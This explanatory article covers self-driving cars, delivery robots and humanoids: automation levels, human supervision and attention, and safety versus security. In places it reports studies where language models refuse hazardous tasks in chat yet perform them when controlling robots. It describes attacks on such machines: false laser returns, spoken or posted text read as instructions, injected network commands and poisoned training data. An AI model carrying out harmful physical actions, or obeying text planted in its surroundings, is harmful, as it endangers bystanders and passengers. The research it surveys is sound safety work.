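# Self-driving cars and robots in public spaces: human supervision, safety and security

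## How a robot in the street differs from a software assistant

Self-driving cars, delivery robots, robot dogs and humanoids move through public places under software control. Some have a person on board or nearby who watches and can take over, while others run without one. A software assistant, such as a chatbot or a program that writes code, may use very similar technology, but it works on text, files and accounts, and the people it affects first are usually those who chose to use it.

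In an assisted car, software steers and brakes while the person in the driving seat remains the driver. A robotaxi carries passengers with nobody at the wheel. Formal levels of automation distinguish the two. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, relayed a report that Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 and wanted 20,000 by the end of 2027. Delivery robots are small wheeled boxes that carry groceries and fast food along the pavement. Robot dogs, used mostly for inspection and patrol, walk on four legs and can climb steps and cross rough ground. Humanoids have arms and usually legs, so they can use doors, tools and shelves made for people.

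### What counts as an embodied agent

An embodied agent is a machine that senses its surroundings, decides with learned software and acts through motors. A factory arm that repeats a fixed path is a preprogrammed robot because it makes no learned decisions. A coding assistant does make them, but it is a software agent because it has no motors. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *From bits to atoms*, a survey of the field, noting that many robots are not embodied agents. They add that researchers can also study embodied agents in simulation, without a physical robot.

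Some machines, such as delivery robots, can change category during a working day. A delivery robot is under human control while a distant person steers it by joystick, and it becomes an embodied agent again when its own software takes over. An assisted car counts as an embodied agent even though a person supervises it, because the software still senses, decides and acts. Software agents can also become embodied. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, Sun and Zhang (2026) gave ordinary coding agents a camera and a set of movement commands, and the agents controlled a robot arm without any special training for it. The same model also edits files on a computer, so whether an agent is embodied depends on the whole system and not on the model alone.

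### The loop, and the layers it runs through

An embodied agent, such as a robot, works in a loop. It senses, decides, acts, and then senses again, because its own actions and everyone else's have changed the scene. Control engineers write this as s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t)), where s(t) is the physical state at time t (positions, speeds, what touches what), a(t) is the action, and f is the physics that determines the next state from these two. A software agent also acts and reads the result, but a file seldom changes on its own while the agent is working on it, whereas a cyclist keeps moving while a robot decides what to do.

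Feng and colleagues divide the equipment behind this loop into four layers, and they apply the division to a connected car.

| Layer | In the car |
|---|---|
| Physical interaction | Cameras, radar, laser scanner, satellite positioning and motion sensors; steering, brakes and motor |
| System and middleware | Operating system, device drivers, and the software and wiring that carry messages between components |
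| Algorithm and decision | Locating the car, recognising objects, predicting their movement, planning a path, controlling the motion |
| Cloud, edge and data | Detailed maps, models on remote servers, fleet data, remote diagnostics, software updates |

Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb. The laser scanner, or lidar, measures the distance to the pedestrian by timing reflected pulses of light. Device drivers and middleware carry the measurement to the decision layer, which recognises a person, predicts their path across the lane and plans a stop. The braking command then travels through the middleware to the brakes. The cloud layer supplied the map and the version of the software that recognised the pedestrian, but it isn't involved during the half-second in which all this happens.

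The boundaries between layers are logical, so a single computer may hold parts of two. Feng and colleagues use the division mainly to trace how failures spread, since a failure rarely stays in the layer where it began.

### What changes when software can move

Most mistakes by a software assistant can be repaired. A person can restore a deleted file from a backup or correct a wrong answer, though some actions, such as making a payment or publishing a secret, are permanent. The physical harm from a collision is hard to reverse, which is why Feng and colleagues treat recovery as a separate requirement in addition to robustness.

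A robot in the street also has very little time to react. If a child steps out in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) and the brakes take hold half a second later, the car covers 13.9 × 0.5 = 6.9 m before it starts to slow. Braking at 7 m/s², a hard stop on a dry road, takes another v²/2a = 13.9²/14 = 13.8 m, for a total of 20.7 m.

If the child is 15 m away, a car travelling at 50 km/h with no software delay stops about a metre short. With the half-second delay, it has only 8.1 m left for braking and hits the child at about 32 km/h. At 100 km/h, the car travels twice as far during the delay, 13.9 m, and needs four times the braking distance, 55 m. A delivery robot moving at a walking pace of 6 km/h travels only 0.8 m in half a second, so a slow machine can tolerate slower software.

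A chatbot user hardly notices a two-second pause, but a car at 50 km/h travels nearly 28 m in that time. Robots therefore tend to run fast motion control alongside slower reasoning. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* that, with this arrangement, a plan can go out of date while the controller is still carrying it out.

A robot in the street also affects bystanders, who never agreed to any terms of use. Chicago has licensed two companies to run delivery robots in parts of the city under a pilot programme that expires after May 2027 unless the City Council acts. By late 2025, more than 800 residents had signed a petition to pause the programme, according to CBS News' *Chicago Ald. Daniel La Spata seeks feedback about rolling delivery robots*. By June 2026, the petition had about 4,400 signatures, according to MyJoyOnline's *'We had to get out of the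 way'*. Its organiser objected that his family had to move aside for a robot on the only part of the street reserved for walking. The operators say their robots avoid obstacles reliably and reduce road traffic.

Nobody consents to each human driver either. A public authority gives permission on everyone's behalf through licences and traffic law, and Chicago's pilot is the same kind of permission. In Glendale, California, robots appeared without such permission or any warning, and a councillor complained that "no one asked us for permission to use the sidewalks".

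Bystanders also give robots instructions. A software assistant can usually treat its user as the person in charge, but a car has to obey a police officer who waves it through a red light and should ignore a prankster who does the same. Hogan reported in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo recalled its robotaxis in November 2026 over problems with closed freeway lanes and with junctions where a person directs traffic.

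Finally, a self-driving car that refuses to move can block the road, whereas a chatbot that declines a request mostly leaves the world as it was. On 1 March 2026 a Waymo car stopped across a road in Austin, Texas, and held up emergency crews on their way to a mass shooting until a police officer moved it, according to Land Line's *Driverless taxi keeps emergency responders from Austin shooting* (2026).

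In a July 2026 notice, *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reported a pattern of driverless cars entering active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, or not responding to flares, smoke and traffic cones. NHTSA rejected the idea that these were rare "edge cases" and told developers that a car in the way of an emergency crew "ceases to be a minor software anomaly".

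*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) gives the example of a robot guide dog whose blind owner tells it to go when going is unsafe. At the kerb, the robot should stay put, but halfway across the road, the same refusal would leave the owner standing in traffic. Because no single response is safe everywhere, a robot must judge where it is before it can refuse safely.

### Does a well-behaved language model make a safe robot?

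Developers train language models to decline harmful requests, and it is tempting to expect a robot under the control of such a model to behave just as well. The argument needs five premises:

1. A model that declines harmful requests in conversation also declines them when it controls a robot.
2. A decision that makes sense in words is safe to carry out.
3. An action that was safe once will be safe the next time.
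4. Small errors stay small.
5. Safe steps and safe components add up to a safe whole.

A model that refuses a dangerous request in chat may still carry it out when it controls a robot. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models on five hazardous tasks, such as putting a screwdriver into a toaster, and changed only the way each model took part. The models refused 73% of the time when a user asked for instructions in text, but only 18% to 25% of the time when they controlled a simulated two-armed robot, depending on the type of control. On a physical robot, they refused in 18% of 612 trials when they set the position of the gripper and in 41% of 252 trials when they set the angles of the joints. One model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused every text request but did not refuse in any of its trials on the physical robot.

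Refusals stayed just as low when the researchers told the models what the objects were, so missing information does not explain the drop. The study is narrow because it used only one wording for each task. It probably overstates how often models refuse, since a model that detects a test tends to refuse more. Sun and Zhang saw no refusals from three OpenAI models across 36 tasks, though some tasks involved rude drawings or damaged electronics rather than danger to a person.

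The other four premises conflict with the four insights in Ma and colleagues' survey. A robotaxi passenger who says "let me out here" illustrates them.

Ma and colleagues first point out that semantic correctness does not imply physical safety. Software can interpret a request perfectly and still choose a movement that physics does not allow. In their example, "quickly grasp a fragile glass", moving that fast may require more grip than friction can provide. Similarly, when a passenger asks a self-driving taxi to stop "here", the spot may be 10 m ahead, but at 50 km/h the car needs 20 m to stop.

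The same action can have very different consequences in different physical states. When a passenger asks a car to stop and open the door, doing so is harmless at an empty kerb but can injure someone if a cyclist is coming up beside the car. Sun, Leet and colleagues tested models with the instruction "put the can on the burner", which is ordinary cooking unless the can holds compressed air. In the 174 runs where the models complied, they never mentioned pressure, explosion or fire, although they name those hazards when asked about the same can in text.

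Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardianBench*, turned this kind of danger into a definition. They score the risk of carrying out an instruction i in a scene v as severity times likelihood, each from 1 to 5, and count a score of 9 or more as unsafe. A latent risk is a case where

H(i) = 0, H(v) = 0, but H(i, v) = 1,

that is, the instruction is harmless on its own, the scene is harmless on its own, and the combination is not. Lighting a candle on a coffee table is fine. Lighting it and placing it on the windowsill, in the same room, puts a flame next to the curtains.

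Lu and colleagues built 1,512 pairs of this sort, with one safe and one unsafe instruction for each picture, and asked models to judge whether each instruction was safe. On average, the 13 models in their main comparison judged both correctly in 24.1% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. Most errors were unsafe instructions judged safe. The models were right about 88.1% of the safe instructions but only 30.1% of the unsafe ones. Most of the models were from 2025, and the pictures were computer-generated. Extra training on the verdicts improved two openly available models substantially, so developers can repair at least part of this weakness.

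The third insight is that errors spread and grow around the loop. Suppose the taxi's software misjudges the kerb's position by half a metre. The car stops with its rear corner in the cycle lane, a cyclist swerves round it, and the software has to respond while letting a passenger out. A robot can correct errors that its sensors pick up by sensing again, but when the sensing itself is wrong, every later decision builds on the error. Ma and colleagues add that components seldom pass on the uncertainty in their outputs, so a robot may carry on at full speed when it ought to slow down and look again.

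Safety is not compositional, meaning that a system made of safe parts can still be unsafe. A self-driving car might receive a lawful request from its passenger, have a clear path to the kerb and brake gently, yet stop in front of a fire station. Ma and colleagues trace failures of this type to information lost between the system's layers. The planner receives a stopping point without the reasons that would make it a bad one, and the controller receives only a path to follow. A separate check on each movement could also approve this stop, since the car hits nothing.

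A model with a good knowledge of hazards is still more useful to a robot than one without it. It is much less certain how far the percentages apply to the street, because none of these experiments involved a car. They used robot arms on tables and pictures of homes. The reasons for failure apply to traffic better than the failure rates do. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review, finds that tests of embodied agents in general also concentrate on simulated households.

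### Safety and security

Safety broadly means freedom from unacceptable harm. When contrasted with security, it means protection against faults and accidents, while security means protection against people who deliberately try to make the machine misbehave. The two are easy to confuse, and Feng and colleagues note that the Chinese word *anquan* covers both.

A self-driving car can brake hard unnecessarily when its lidar receives a false return, a laser pulse that no obstacle in the lane reflected, and its decision layer registers an object. This is a safety problem if the pulse came from an unlucky reflection, and a security problem that causes a safety problem if someone aimed a laser at the sensor. The driver behind faces the same danger either way. At 50 km/h, a following car that brakes just as hard but half a second later needs a gap of at least 6.9 m to avoid a crash.

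Feng and colleagues merge the two ideas, defining safety as a system's ability to remain controllable, interpretable, recoverable and aligned with human intent under both faults and attacks. That suits an engineer whose machine has to withstand both. The distinction still matters for evidence, because engineers can estimate how often stray reflections occur if they do enough test driving, whereas an attacker chooses the place and time and can return with a different method after a repair. Millions of uneventful kilometres are therefore much better evidence about the risk of accidents than about the risk of attacks.

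### Where an attacker can stand

An attacker in the street has no access to the software, but can influence what a machine's sensors pick up or stand in its way. For example, the attacker can send a false laser return to the sensors of passing machines.

A passenger, customer or passer-by can attack a robot with words alone if those words reach a language model with some influence over what the robot does. A robot that takes no spoken or written instructions cannot be attacked this way. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) makes the more general point that each new capability enlarges the attack surface, meaning all the places where an outsider can influence a system. A door lock with face recognition exposes only its perception. A museum guide robot adds dialogue, a self-driving car adds route planning, and a humanoid adds physical contact with people.

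An attacker on the network, who may be in another country, reaches the middleware or the cloud layer. Feng and colleagues describe an intruder who joins a robot's internal messaging and sends a false speed command, which bypasses the robot's perception and decision-making. They also describe contaminated training data, whose effects appear much later and far from the tampering. Since a fleet shares its updates and models, an attack through the cloud layer could affect many machines at once.

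A written sign falls between two of these positions. The person who puts it up needs only access to the street, but if the robot's model reads the text and treats it as an instruction, the sign has the same effect as a spoken instruction. Ma and colleagues report that embodied agents often accept text in their surroundings as true. A defence that checks only spoken and typed input would miss the sign.

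## Levels of driving automation and what each asks of a person

An assisted car and a robotaxi may share cameras, computers and much of their software, but they differ in what a person has to do. Carmakers and regulators usually describe that difference with six numbered levels. SAE International, an association of engineers in the car, lorry and aerospace industries, defines the levels in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard better known as J3016. The standard is voluntary, although China, for one, has written mandatory rules around its levels.

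A 2026 edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* has probably replaced the 2021 edition. A standards dealer lists it as the current revision, dated 20 September 2026, with 52 pages instead of 41. According to the dealer's summary, the levels still run from 0 to 5, but Level 5 is now worded as automated driving "under all conditions in which humans can drive". The definitions below are from the 2021 edition, which makers used to classify most of the products on the road in December 2026.

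### The terms

The dynamic driving task is everything a driver does from moment to moment in traffic: steering, controlling speed, watching for and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It excludes choosing the destination, route and departure time, so a passenger who types an address into a robotaxi is not driving.

A system counts as driving automation only if it performs part of the driving task continuously. Automatic emergency braking acts only for a moment, so a car with only this feature is at Level 0. Ordinary cruise control is also Level 0, because it holds a speed without reacting to the car in front. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a gap to the car in front, is Level 1.

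The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work, such as driving on motorways in daylight and dry weather at less than 60 km/h. The conditions must all hold at once, so a snowy motorway at noon is outside this domain. A short stretch of faded lane markings need not put the car outside the domain if the system can follow the map or the car ahead until the markings return.

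Fallback is the response when the system fails or leaves its domain. Either a person takes over the driving, or the person or the system brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable, stopped state. The vehicle might pull onto the hard shoulder or, sometimes, stop in its lane. The risk is only as low as can be achieved at the time, and a stopped car may still block others, as when a Waymo car held up emergency crews in Austin.

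SAE International treats driving and fallback as separate abilities. A system may drive well for hours and still be unable to pull onto the shoulder when its radar fails.

### From the terms to the levels

Five questions are enough to place a system. The first "no" gives the level.

1. Does it continuously control steering or speed? If not, it is Level 0.
2. Does it control both at once? If not, it is Level 1.
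3. Does it also do all the watching and responding? If not, it is Level 2.
4. Does it also perform the fallback whenever one is necessary? If not, it is Level 3.
5. Does it work wherever and whenever a typical driver could reasonably drive? If not, it is Level 4. If it does, it is Level 5.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road and responds | Who is the fallback | Where it works |
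|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system, one task each | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2 | System | Driver, who also supervises the system | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3 | System | System | A person who must take over on request | Limited conditions |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a typical driver could drive |

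The line between Levels 2 and 3 matters most to the person in the driving seat. At Level 2 that person is still driving, even with hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals. At Level 3 an automated driving system does all the driving, and the person becomes what SAE International calls a fallback-ready user. This user doesn't have to watch the road but must notice a request to take over, as people notice a ringing telephone without watching it. At Levels 4 and 5 everyone in the car is a passenger, and no one has to be ready to take over.

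A Level 5 car may still pull over and wait in conditions that would also stop a competent driver, such as a white-out or a flood. Kommersant's *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*, a short guide to the levels, reported that no system had reached Level 5 by early 2026.

Strictly, a level applies to a feature, not a car. On one trip, a driver could leave home at Level 0, switch on adaptive cruise control (Level 1), add automated steering on the motorway (Level 2), hand over to a traffic-jam system (Level 3), and get out at the car park while the car finds a space by itself (Level 4).

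### A role, not a grade

The level describes the role the maker designed for the person, not how well the software drives or how well the person performs that role. A driver who ignores the road at Level 1 is still the driver, and a fallback-ready user who falls asleep at Level 3 is still the fallback-ready user, even though they can't take over.

Mercedes-Benz sells both Level 2 and Level 3 systems, and its Level 2 system works in more places. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reported that the company would begin offering a point-to-point driver-assistance system in selected California cities in December 2026. Such a system follows a route through ordinary streets, but the driver has to supervise it, so it is Level 2. The company's Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, works only on approved motorways, in suitable weather, at up to 95 km/h in Germany. In *Why level 2+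 is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), S&P Global expected Mercedes to drop Drive Pilot from two models during 2026, and reported that BMW was discontinuing its own Level 3 system because demand was too weak to make it profitable.

Slow, driverless airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have met the definition of Level 4 for decades, since barriers keep everyone else out and the system can always stop by itself. SAE International notes that a Level 3 system for open roads in bad weather is technically much harder to build than these shuttles, even though its level is lower.

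Suppose a Level 2 car makes one serious mistake every 10,000 km. Someone who drives 15,000 km a year will encounter about three in two years, and the maker has not promised that the car will recognise any of them. The car needs a driver for those three occasions, and nobody knows when they will come. A shuttle that covers the same 400 metres all day may need no one, because its maker has removed the situations it cannot handle.

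### Hard cases

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, brakes, changes lanes and makes turns along a whole route, including in cities. It is Level 2 because the driver must watch and correct it. The argument for a higher level is that it is an unfinished Level 4 system whose owners are in effect test drivers, and J3016 gives a prototype the level of the product it is meant to become. But that rule concerns the design of the product that goes on sale, and Tesla sells a supervised product under this name. If Tesla released the same software with an assurance that nobody need watch it, that would be a different feature at a different level.

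Hands-free motorway systems are also Level 2. Barbara Wendling, then chair of the J3016 committee, used General Motors' Super Cruise to explain why to SAE International in 2021. A camera checks the driver's face, and the system switches itself off if the driver is inattentive for too long. It does not guarantee a warning whenever something goes wrong, so the driver has to keep supervising rather than wait for one. Under newer United Nations rules, such systems may start changing lanes or overtaking without separate approval from the driver. Vezess' *Érdekes döntést hozott az ENSZ, a magyar autósokat is érintheti* (2026), a Hungarian report on the rules, notes that the driver is still responsible if the manoeuvre causes an accident.

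When the jam clears or a crash blocks the road, a Level 3 traffic-jam system requests a takeover and keeps driving for at least several seconds. In five seconds, for example, a car covers 83 m at 60 km/h and 181 m at 130 km/h, the highest speed that UN rules now permit for Level 3. The software has to handle whatever happens over that distance, and Wendling noted that German law already ruled out handing over control in the middle of an emergency.

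If the person does not respond, some Level 3 cars will brake to a halt in their lane, but this does not make them Level 4. A Level 4 system has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself whenever it needs to. A car that can pull onto a hard shoulder does not qualify if it might fail on a bridge that has no shoulder.

A Waymo robotaxi is Level 4 because its passengers take no part in the driving, but it serves only certain areas, which rules out Level 5. It is still Level 4 if remote staff only advise it, for example by confirming that an object in its lane is an empty bag. A robotaxi that relied on a remote driver to get it out of trouble would be Level 3, even with nobody in the driving seat.

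A passenger cannot tell by looking whether a robotaxi with an employee aboard is Level 2 or Level 4, because the level depends on the system's design. If the company designed the system to run without anyone and the employee is there to supervise a test, the system is Level 4, even though the employee watches the road exactly as a Level 2 driver would. If the design permanently depends on the employee watching the road, it is Level 2. The words "Level 4" on such a car are therefore evidence of what the company intends, but not that the car is ready to travel without the employee.

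A vehicle without a steering wheel could be Level 3, 4 or 5. Tesla's Cybercab and the robotaxis of Zoox, an Amazon company, have no wheel, so nobody inside can take over in the usual way. SAE International calls a vehicle designed for driverless operation on every trip an "ADS-dedicated vehicle" (ADS stands for automated driving system). Most such vehicles would be Level 4, but one could be Level 3 if a remote person stood ready to take over, and Level 5 only if it could go wherever an ordinary driver could.

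Conversely, a driver need not sit in the driving seat. Some cars park themselves while the owner stands outside holding down a button on the key. If a dog runs into the car's path, the owner releases the button and the car stops. Because the owner is watching the surroundings and responding to them, the owner is a remote driver using a Level 2 feature. An owner who held the button from the back seat would also be a remote driver.

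### Objections to the numbers

SAE International calls its levels of driving automation nominal, meaning that the numbers are names for categories and do not rank them by merit, sophistication or order of arrival. Many people still read the levels as a ranking in which Level 4 is better than Level 3 and Level 5 is the goal.

Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, reply that people still use the numbers as a ranking despite the disclaimer. The disclaimer is also not very convincing on the standard's own terms, because each step from 0 to 5 removes one more duty or restriction. The levels are therefore ordered by how much the system takes over from the person, which is easy to mistake for a ranking of quality.

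Kim and colleagues also object that a single number combines the human role with the system's capability and the conditions in which it works. SAE International concedes part of this. It describes role and conditions as independent but combines them "for simplicity", and it recommends stating the operational design domain alongside the level. A description such as "Level 4, on these streets, below 40 km/h" is useful, but advertisements and headlines tend to give only the level.

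It is less clear how much confusion the level numbers cause. Kim and colleagues cite a survey in which 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car, before the first Level 3 car had reached the European market. Product names and news coverage could explain that belief as well as the levels can. Kim and colleagues' own evidence comes from a workshop of seven experts and a selection of documents, which can reveal problems but not show how common they are.

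A review of the owner's manuals for six Level 2 systems, including Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise, found that they used brand names instead of levels. SAE International expects makers to explain a system's limits in documents such as the manual, but a driver reading these manuals would not find the system's level.

Even specialists confuse the terms. Kim and colleagues list lane-keeping assistance as Level 1, but SAE International leaves it out of the levels because it intervenes only momentarily. SAE reserves Level 1 for steering that works continuously.

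Another complaint concerns "Level 2+", an industry label that suppliers such as ZF and Mobileye use for hands-free systems. S&P Global also writes of "L2++". Wendling bluntly rejected such intermediate levels in 2021: "There are no in-betweens!" A system either needs someone to watch the road or it doesn't, and one that drives by itself except when it makes mistakes still needs someone watching.

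The "Level 2+" label is still useful, because Level 2 covers both a car that only keeps its lane while the driver holds the wheel and a car that takes its owner across a city, and a buyer would reasonably want to know which is which. But the plus sign suggests that the car is close to Level 3, where the driver may look away. In October 2025, a Changan car in assisted mode hit a stalled trailer on an expressway in Jiangxi, China, killing three members of a family. The driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds, and investigators named over-reliance and distraction as the main causes. City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability*, which recounts the crash, expects China's new mandatory standards to end labels such as "L2.9".

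A more serious objection is that a maker can choose a system's level by declaring what it intends the system to do. SAE International acknowledges that levels are "assigned, rather than measured" and that no set of tests could conclusively establish one.

A company that declares its system Level 4 but relies on the driver to take over has got the level wrong, because the design contradicts the definition. Wendling added that a company that sold a Level 2 system as Level 3 would face serious liability, and that its competitors would probably expose it.

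Those pressures discourage companies from claiming too much automation but do little to stop them from claiming too little. According to S&P Global, the manufacturer is liable at Level 3 and above, and carmakers have turned to advanced Level 2 systems partly because these stay below that threshold. A maker can therefore build a car that does almost all the driving, call it Level 2, and leave the responsibility with the driver. J3016 does not prevent this, because the classification is correct under its definitions. Determining whether a person can perform the role the maker has assigned requires separate evidence about drivers.

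### Other ways to draw the lines

Carmakers and journalists often label the levels "hands on", "hands off", "eyes off" and "mind off". These labels are easy to remember, and "eyes off" marks the step from Level 2 to Level 3 well. "Hands off" is a less reliable guide to the level. Kommersant uses it for Level 2, but under the UN rules that Vezess describes, drivers using Level 2 systems may let go of the wheel only on motorways. S&P Global reports that drivers in mainland China may not let go even at Level 3.

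Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) uses three modes, following Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme. In assisted mode, the driver keeps full responsibility. In automated mode, the vehicle is responsible, but the driver must take over when asked. In autonomous mode, the vehicle needs no driver. Kim and colleagues suggest four similar categories for the public: manual driving, assisted driving, supervised automation and unsupervised automation. For experts, they suggest a more detailed scheme that would describe the system and the human role separately. Nobody has shown that drivers understand their duties better under these names, and Kim and colleagues admit that a clearly better scheme is hard to find.

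Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 starts from legal responsibility. Under the Act, a car counts as driving itself only if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. This excludes every Level 2 system, however capable. While an authorised self-driving feature is on, the person at the controls is the "user-in-charge", who is not responsible for how the car drives but keeps other duties, such as insurance, and must take over when properly requested. If a journey needs no user-in-charge, a licensed operator takes responsibility for the vehicle.

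| SAE level | Body labels, as matched by Kommersant | BASt mode | Person at the controls in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hands on | Assisted | Driver |
| 2 | Hands off | Assisted | Driver |
| 3 | Eyes off | Automated | User-in-charge, if the feature has authorisation |
| 4 | Mind off | Autonomous | User-in-charge, or nobody |
| 5 | Steering wheel optional | Autonomous | User-in-charge, or nobody |

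The British approach answers the objection about declared intentions better than J3016 does, because the government decides whether a feature qualifies as self-driving instead of taking the maker's word for it. It is less useful for the many cars whose makers will never apply for that status. Drivers of those cars keep the usual legal responsibilities, and the Act doesn't describe in any more detail what the cars can do.

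### Delivery robots and humanoids

J3016 covers motor vehicles on roads, so it includes a driverless delivery van but not a delivery robot on the pavement. China's standard for Levels 3 and 4 is similarly limited. According to Qazinform's *China releases safety standards for autonomous vehicles*, it applies to vehicles in categories M and N, which are essentially passenger and goods vehicles with at least four wheels.

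The definitions could in principle be extended easily to delivery robots on the pavement, which steer, control their speed and watch for obstacles, and so perform something like a dynamic driving task. The human roles fit less well because nobody sits in the robot. Only remote staff could act as driver or fallback, and steering by joystick is not automation at any level. Pedestrians are the people most exposed to the robot, but they have no role in the scheme. They could infer from a label such as "Level 4" that the robot can stop by itself, but not whether it will stop in the middle of a narrow pavement and force a wheelchair user into the road.

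Humanoid robots lack the single, well-defined task on which the levels depend. A humanoid might open doors unaided, need a supervisor while it carries a pan of hot oil, and rely on a remote operator to load a dishwasher. Assigning a single level to the whole robot would hide those differences. A maker could instead state, for each task, who performs it, who watches, who steps in and under what conditions it works, as SAE International does for the features of a car. The conditions would have to include the objects the robot handles and the people it touches, as well as the place.

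The minimal risk condition would need a new definition for robots. A car stays where it is once it has stopped and switched off its motor, but a two-legged robot needs power to keep its balance, so switching off its motors can make it fall on someone nearby. Freezing in position is also dangerous if the robot is holding a pan over a child or supporting someone on the stairs.

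## Supervised self-driving and the limits of human attention

Supervised self-driving, or Level 2, requires the driver to watch the road throughout. This classification is not evidence that people can do so, and decades of research on attention suggest that they do it badly over long stretches.

A person supervising a self-driving car has to notice its errors, understand them, and act in time. If the car approaches a queue of stopped traffic without slowing, for example, the driver has to see that the speed is not dropping, realise that the software has missed the queue and is not just braking late, and then brake. A supervisor has to work out what the car will do next from its movements, whereas people who drive for themselves already know because they control it.

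Answering a takeover request in a Level 3 car is easier than supervising a Level 2 car, because the Level 3 car alerts the driver. A driver who falls asleep in a Level 2 car is no longer supervising it, even though they are still the driver.

The usual argument for these systems is that they are safe because a human can always intervene. That is true only if the driver is watching, sees the error, has time to act and knows what to do. Each step depends on the one before, so the chances multiply:

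P(caught) = P(watching) × P(sees it, if watching) × P(has time, if seen) × P(acts correctly, if in time)

If each of the four steps succeeds 90% of the time, the driver catches only about 66% of errors (0.9⁴). To catch 99%, the driver would need to succeed about 99.75% of the time at every step.

### Why a better machine can have a worse supervisor

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a task because they think people do it unreliably, then ask a person to check that the automation is working. They also leave that person the parts they could not automate, which tend to be the hardest. The operator's skills fade without practice, so they may be less able to take over in an emergency, when the situation is most unusual.

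Bainbridge drew on research into vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something rare. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a dial in even steps and report the occasional double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second. Bainbridge concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

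Watching a road is more interesting than watching Mackworth's dial, so his percentages do not apply to driving. Airline pilots supervise automation with an excellent safety record, but they train repeatedly for failures, work in pairs and, at cruising altitude, often have minutes to sort out a problem. A driver usually has seconds and may have had no training with the system.

An example with invented numbers shows what this can do to safety. Let m be the average distance between the car's errors and c the share of them that the driver catches. The average distance between uncaught errors is then

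D = m / (1 − c).

A car that errs every 100 miles keeps its driver alert. If the driver catches 99% of the errors, one goes uncaught every 100 / 0.01 = 10,000 miles. The driver of a car that errs every 10,000 miles comes to trust it and catches fewer of its errors. If that driver catches half, one goes uncaught every 10,000 / 0.5 = 20,000 miles. Making the car err 100 times less often therefore only halves the rate of uncaught errors.

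The pair can even get worse on the way.

| Miles between errors | Share the driver catches | Miles between uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 80% | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 20,000 |

In the middle row, the car makes a tenth as many errors as in the first row, but the driver misses 20 times as large a share of them, so twice as many errors go uncaught. Better software reduces the number of uncaught errors only if the car's error rate falls by a larger factor than the driver's miss rate rises.

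At an average of 40 mph, the driver of the first car corrects it about every two and a half hours. The driver of the best car waits 250 hours for an error, far longer than any wait in Mackworth's experiment. The example leaves out how serious the errors are, and its catch rates are invented because nobody has published one for a car on sale. The rarity of errors makes the driver's task hard and also makes the catch rate hard to measure. If errors come every 10,000 miles, a 12,000-mile trial will probably include one or two, so researchers usually stage the errors in a simulator or on a test track.

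### Whether drivers watch

Trials with real cars can at least record where people look and what they do with their hands. Reagan and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, lent cars to 20 volunteers for a month. Half drove a Volvo with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the car in front. By the end of the month, the Volvo drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement while using Pilot Assist as they had been at the start. Ten drivers are too few for a precise estimate, but a short test with new users would have missed this change over time.

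Professional supervisors have the same difficulty. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a car under the control of an automated driving system. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

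The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and did not correctly predict her path. It detected an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, and Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms. The employee in the driving seat had been looking down at a phone streaming a television programme, and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

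The NTSB identified the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but it also faulted Uber for doing little to address operators' complacency. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one, and supervisors seldom reviewed footage from the camera that recorded the operator. The operator had the same task as a Level 2 driver and was paid to do it, but still looked away from the road.

### How a car judges attention

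Carmakers try to keep drivers watching the road by monitoring them with sensors in the steering wheel and cameras in the cabin. A torque sensor measures the small twisting force of hands on the wheel, while a capacitive sensor detects skin contact. A cabin camera, usually with infrared light so that it works at night, estimates where the head and eyes point and how far the eyelids have closed. A common measure of drowsiness is the share of a minute that the eyelids are at least 80% closed. If the readings suggest inattention, the car typically shows a message, then sounds an alarm, and finally slows down or locks the driver out of the self-driving system.

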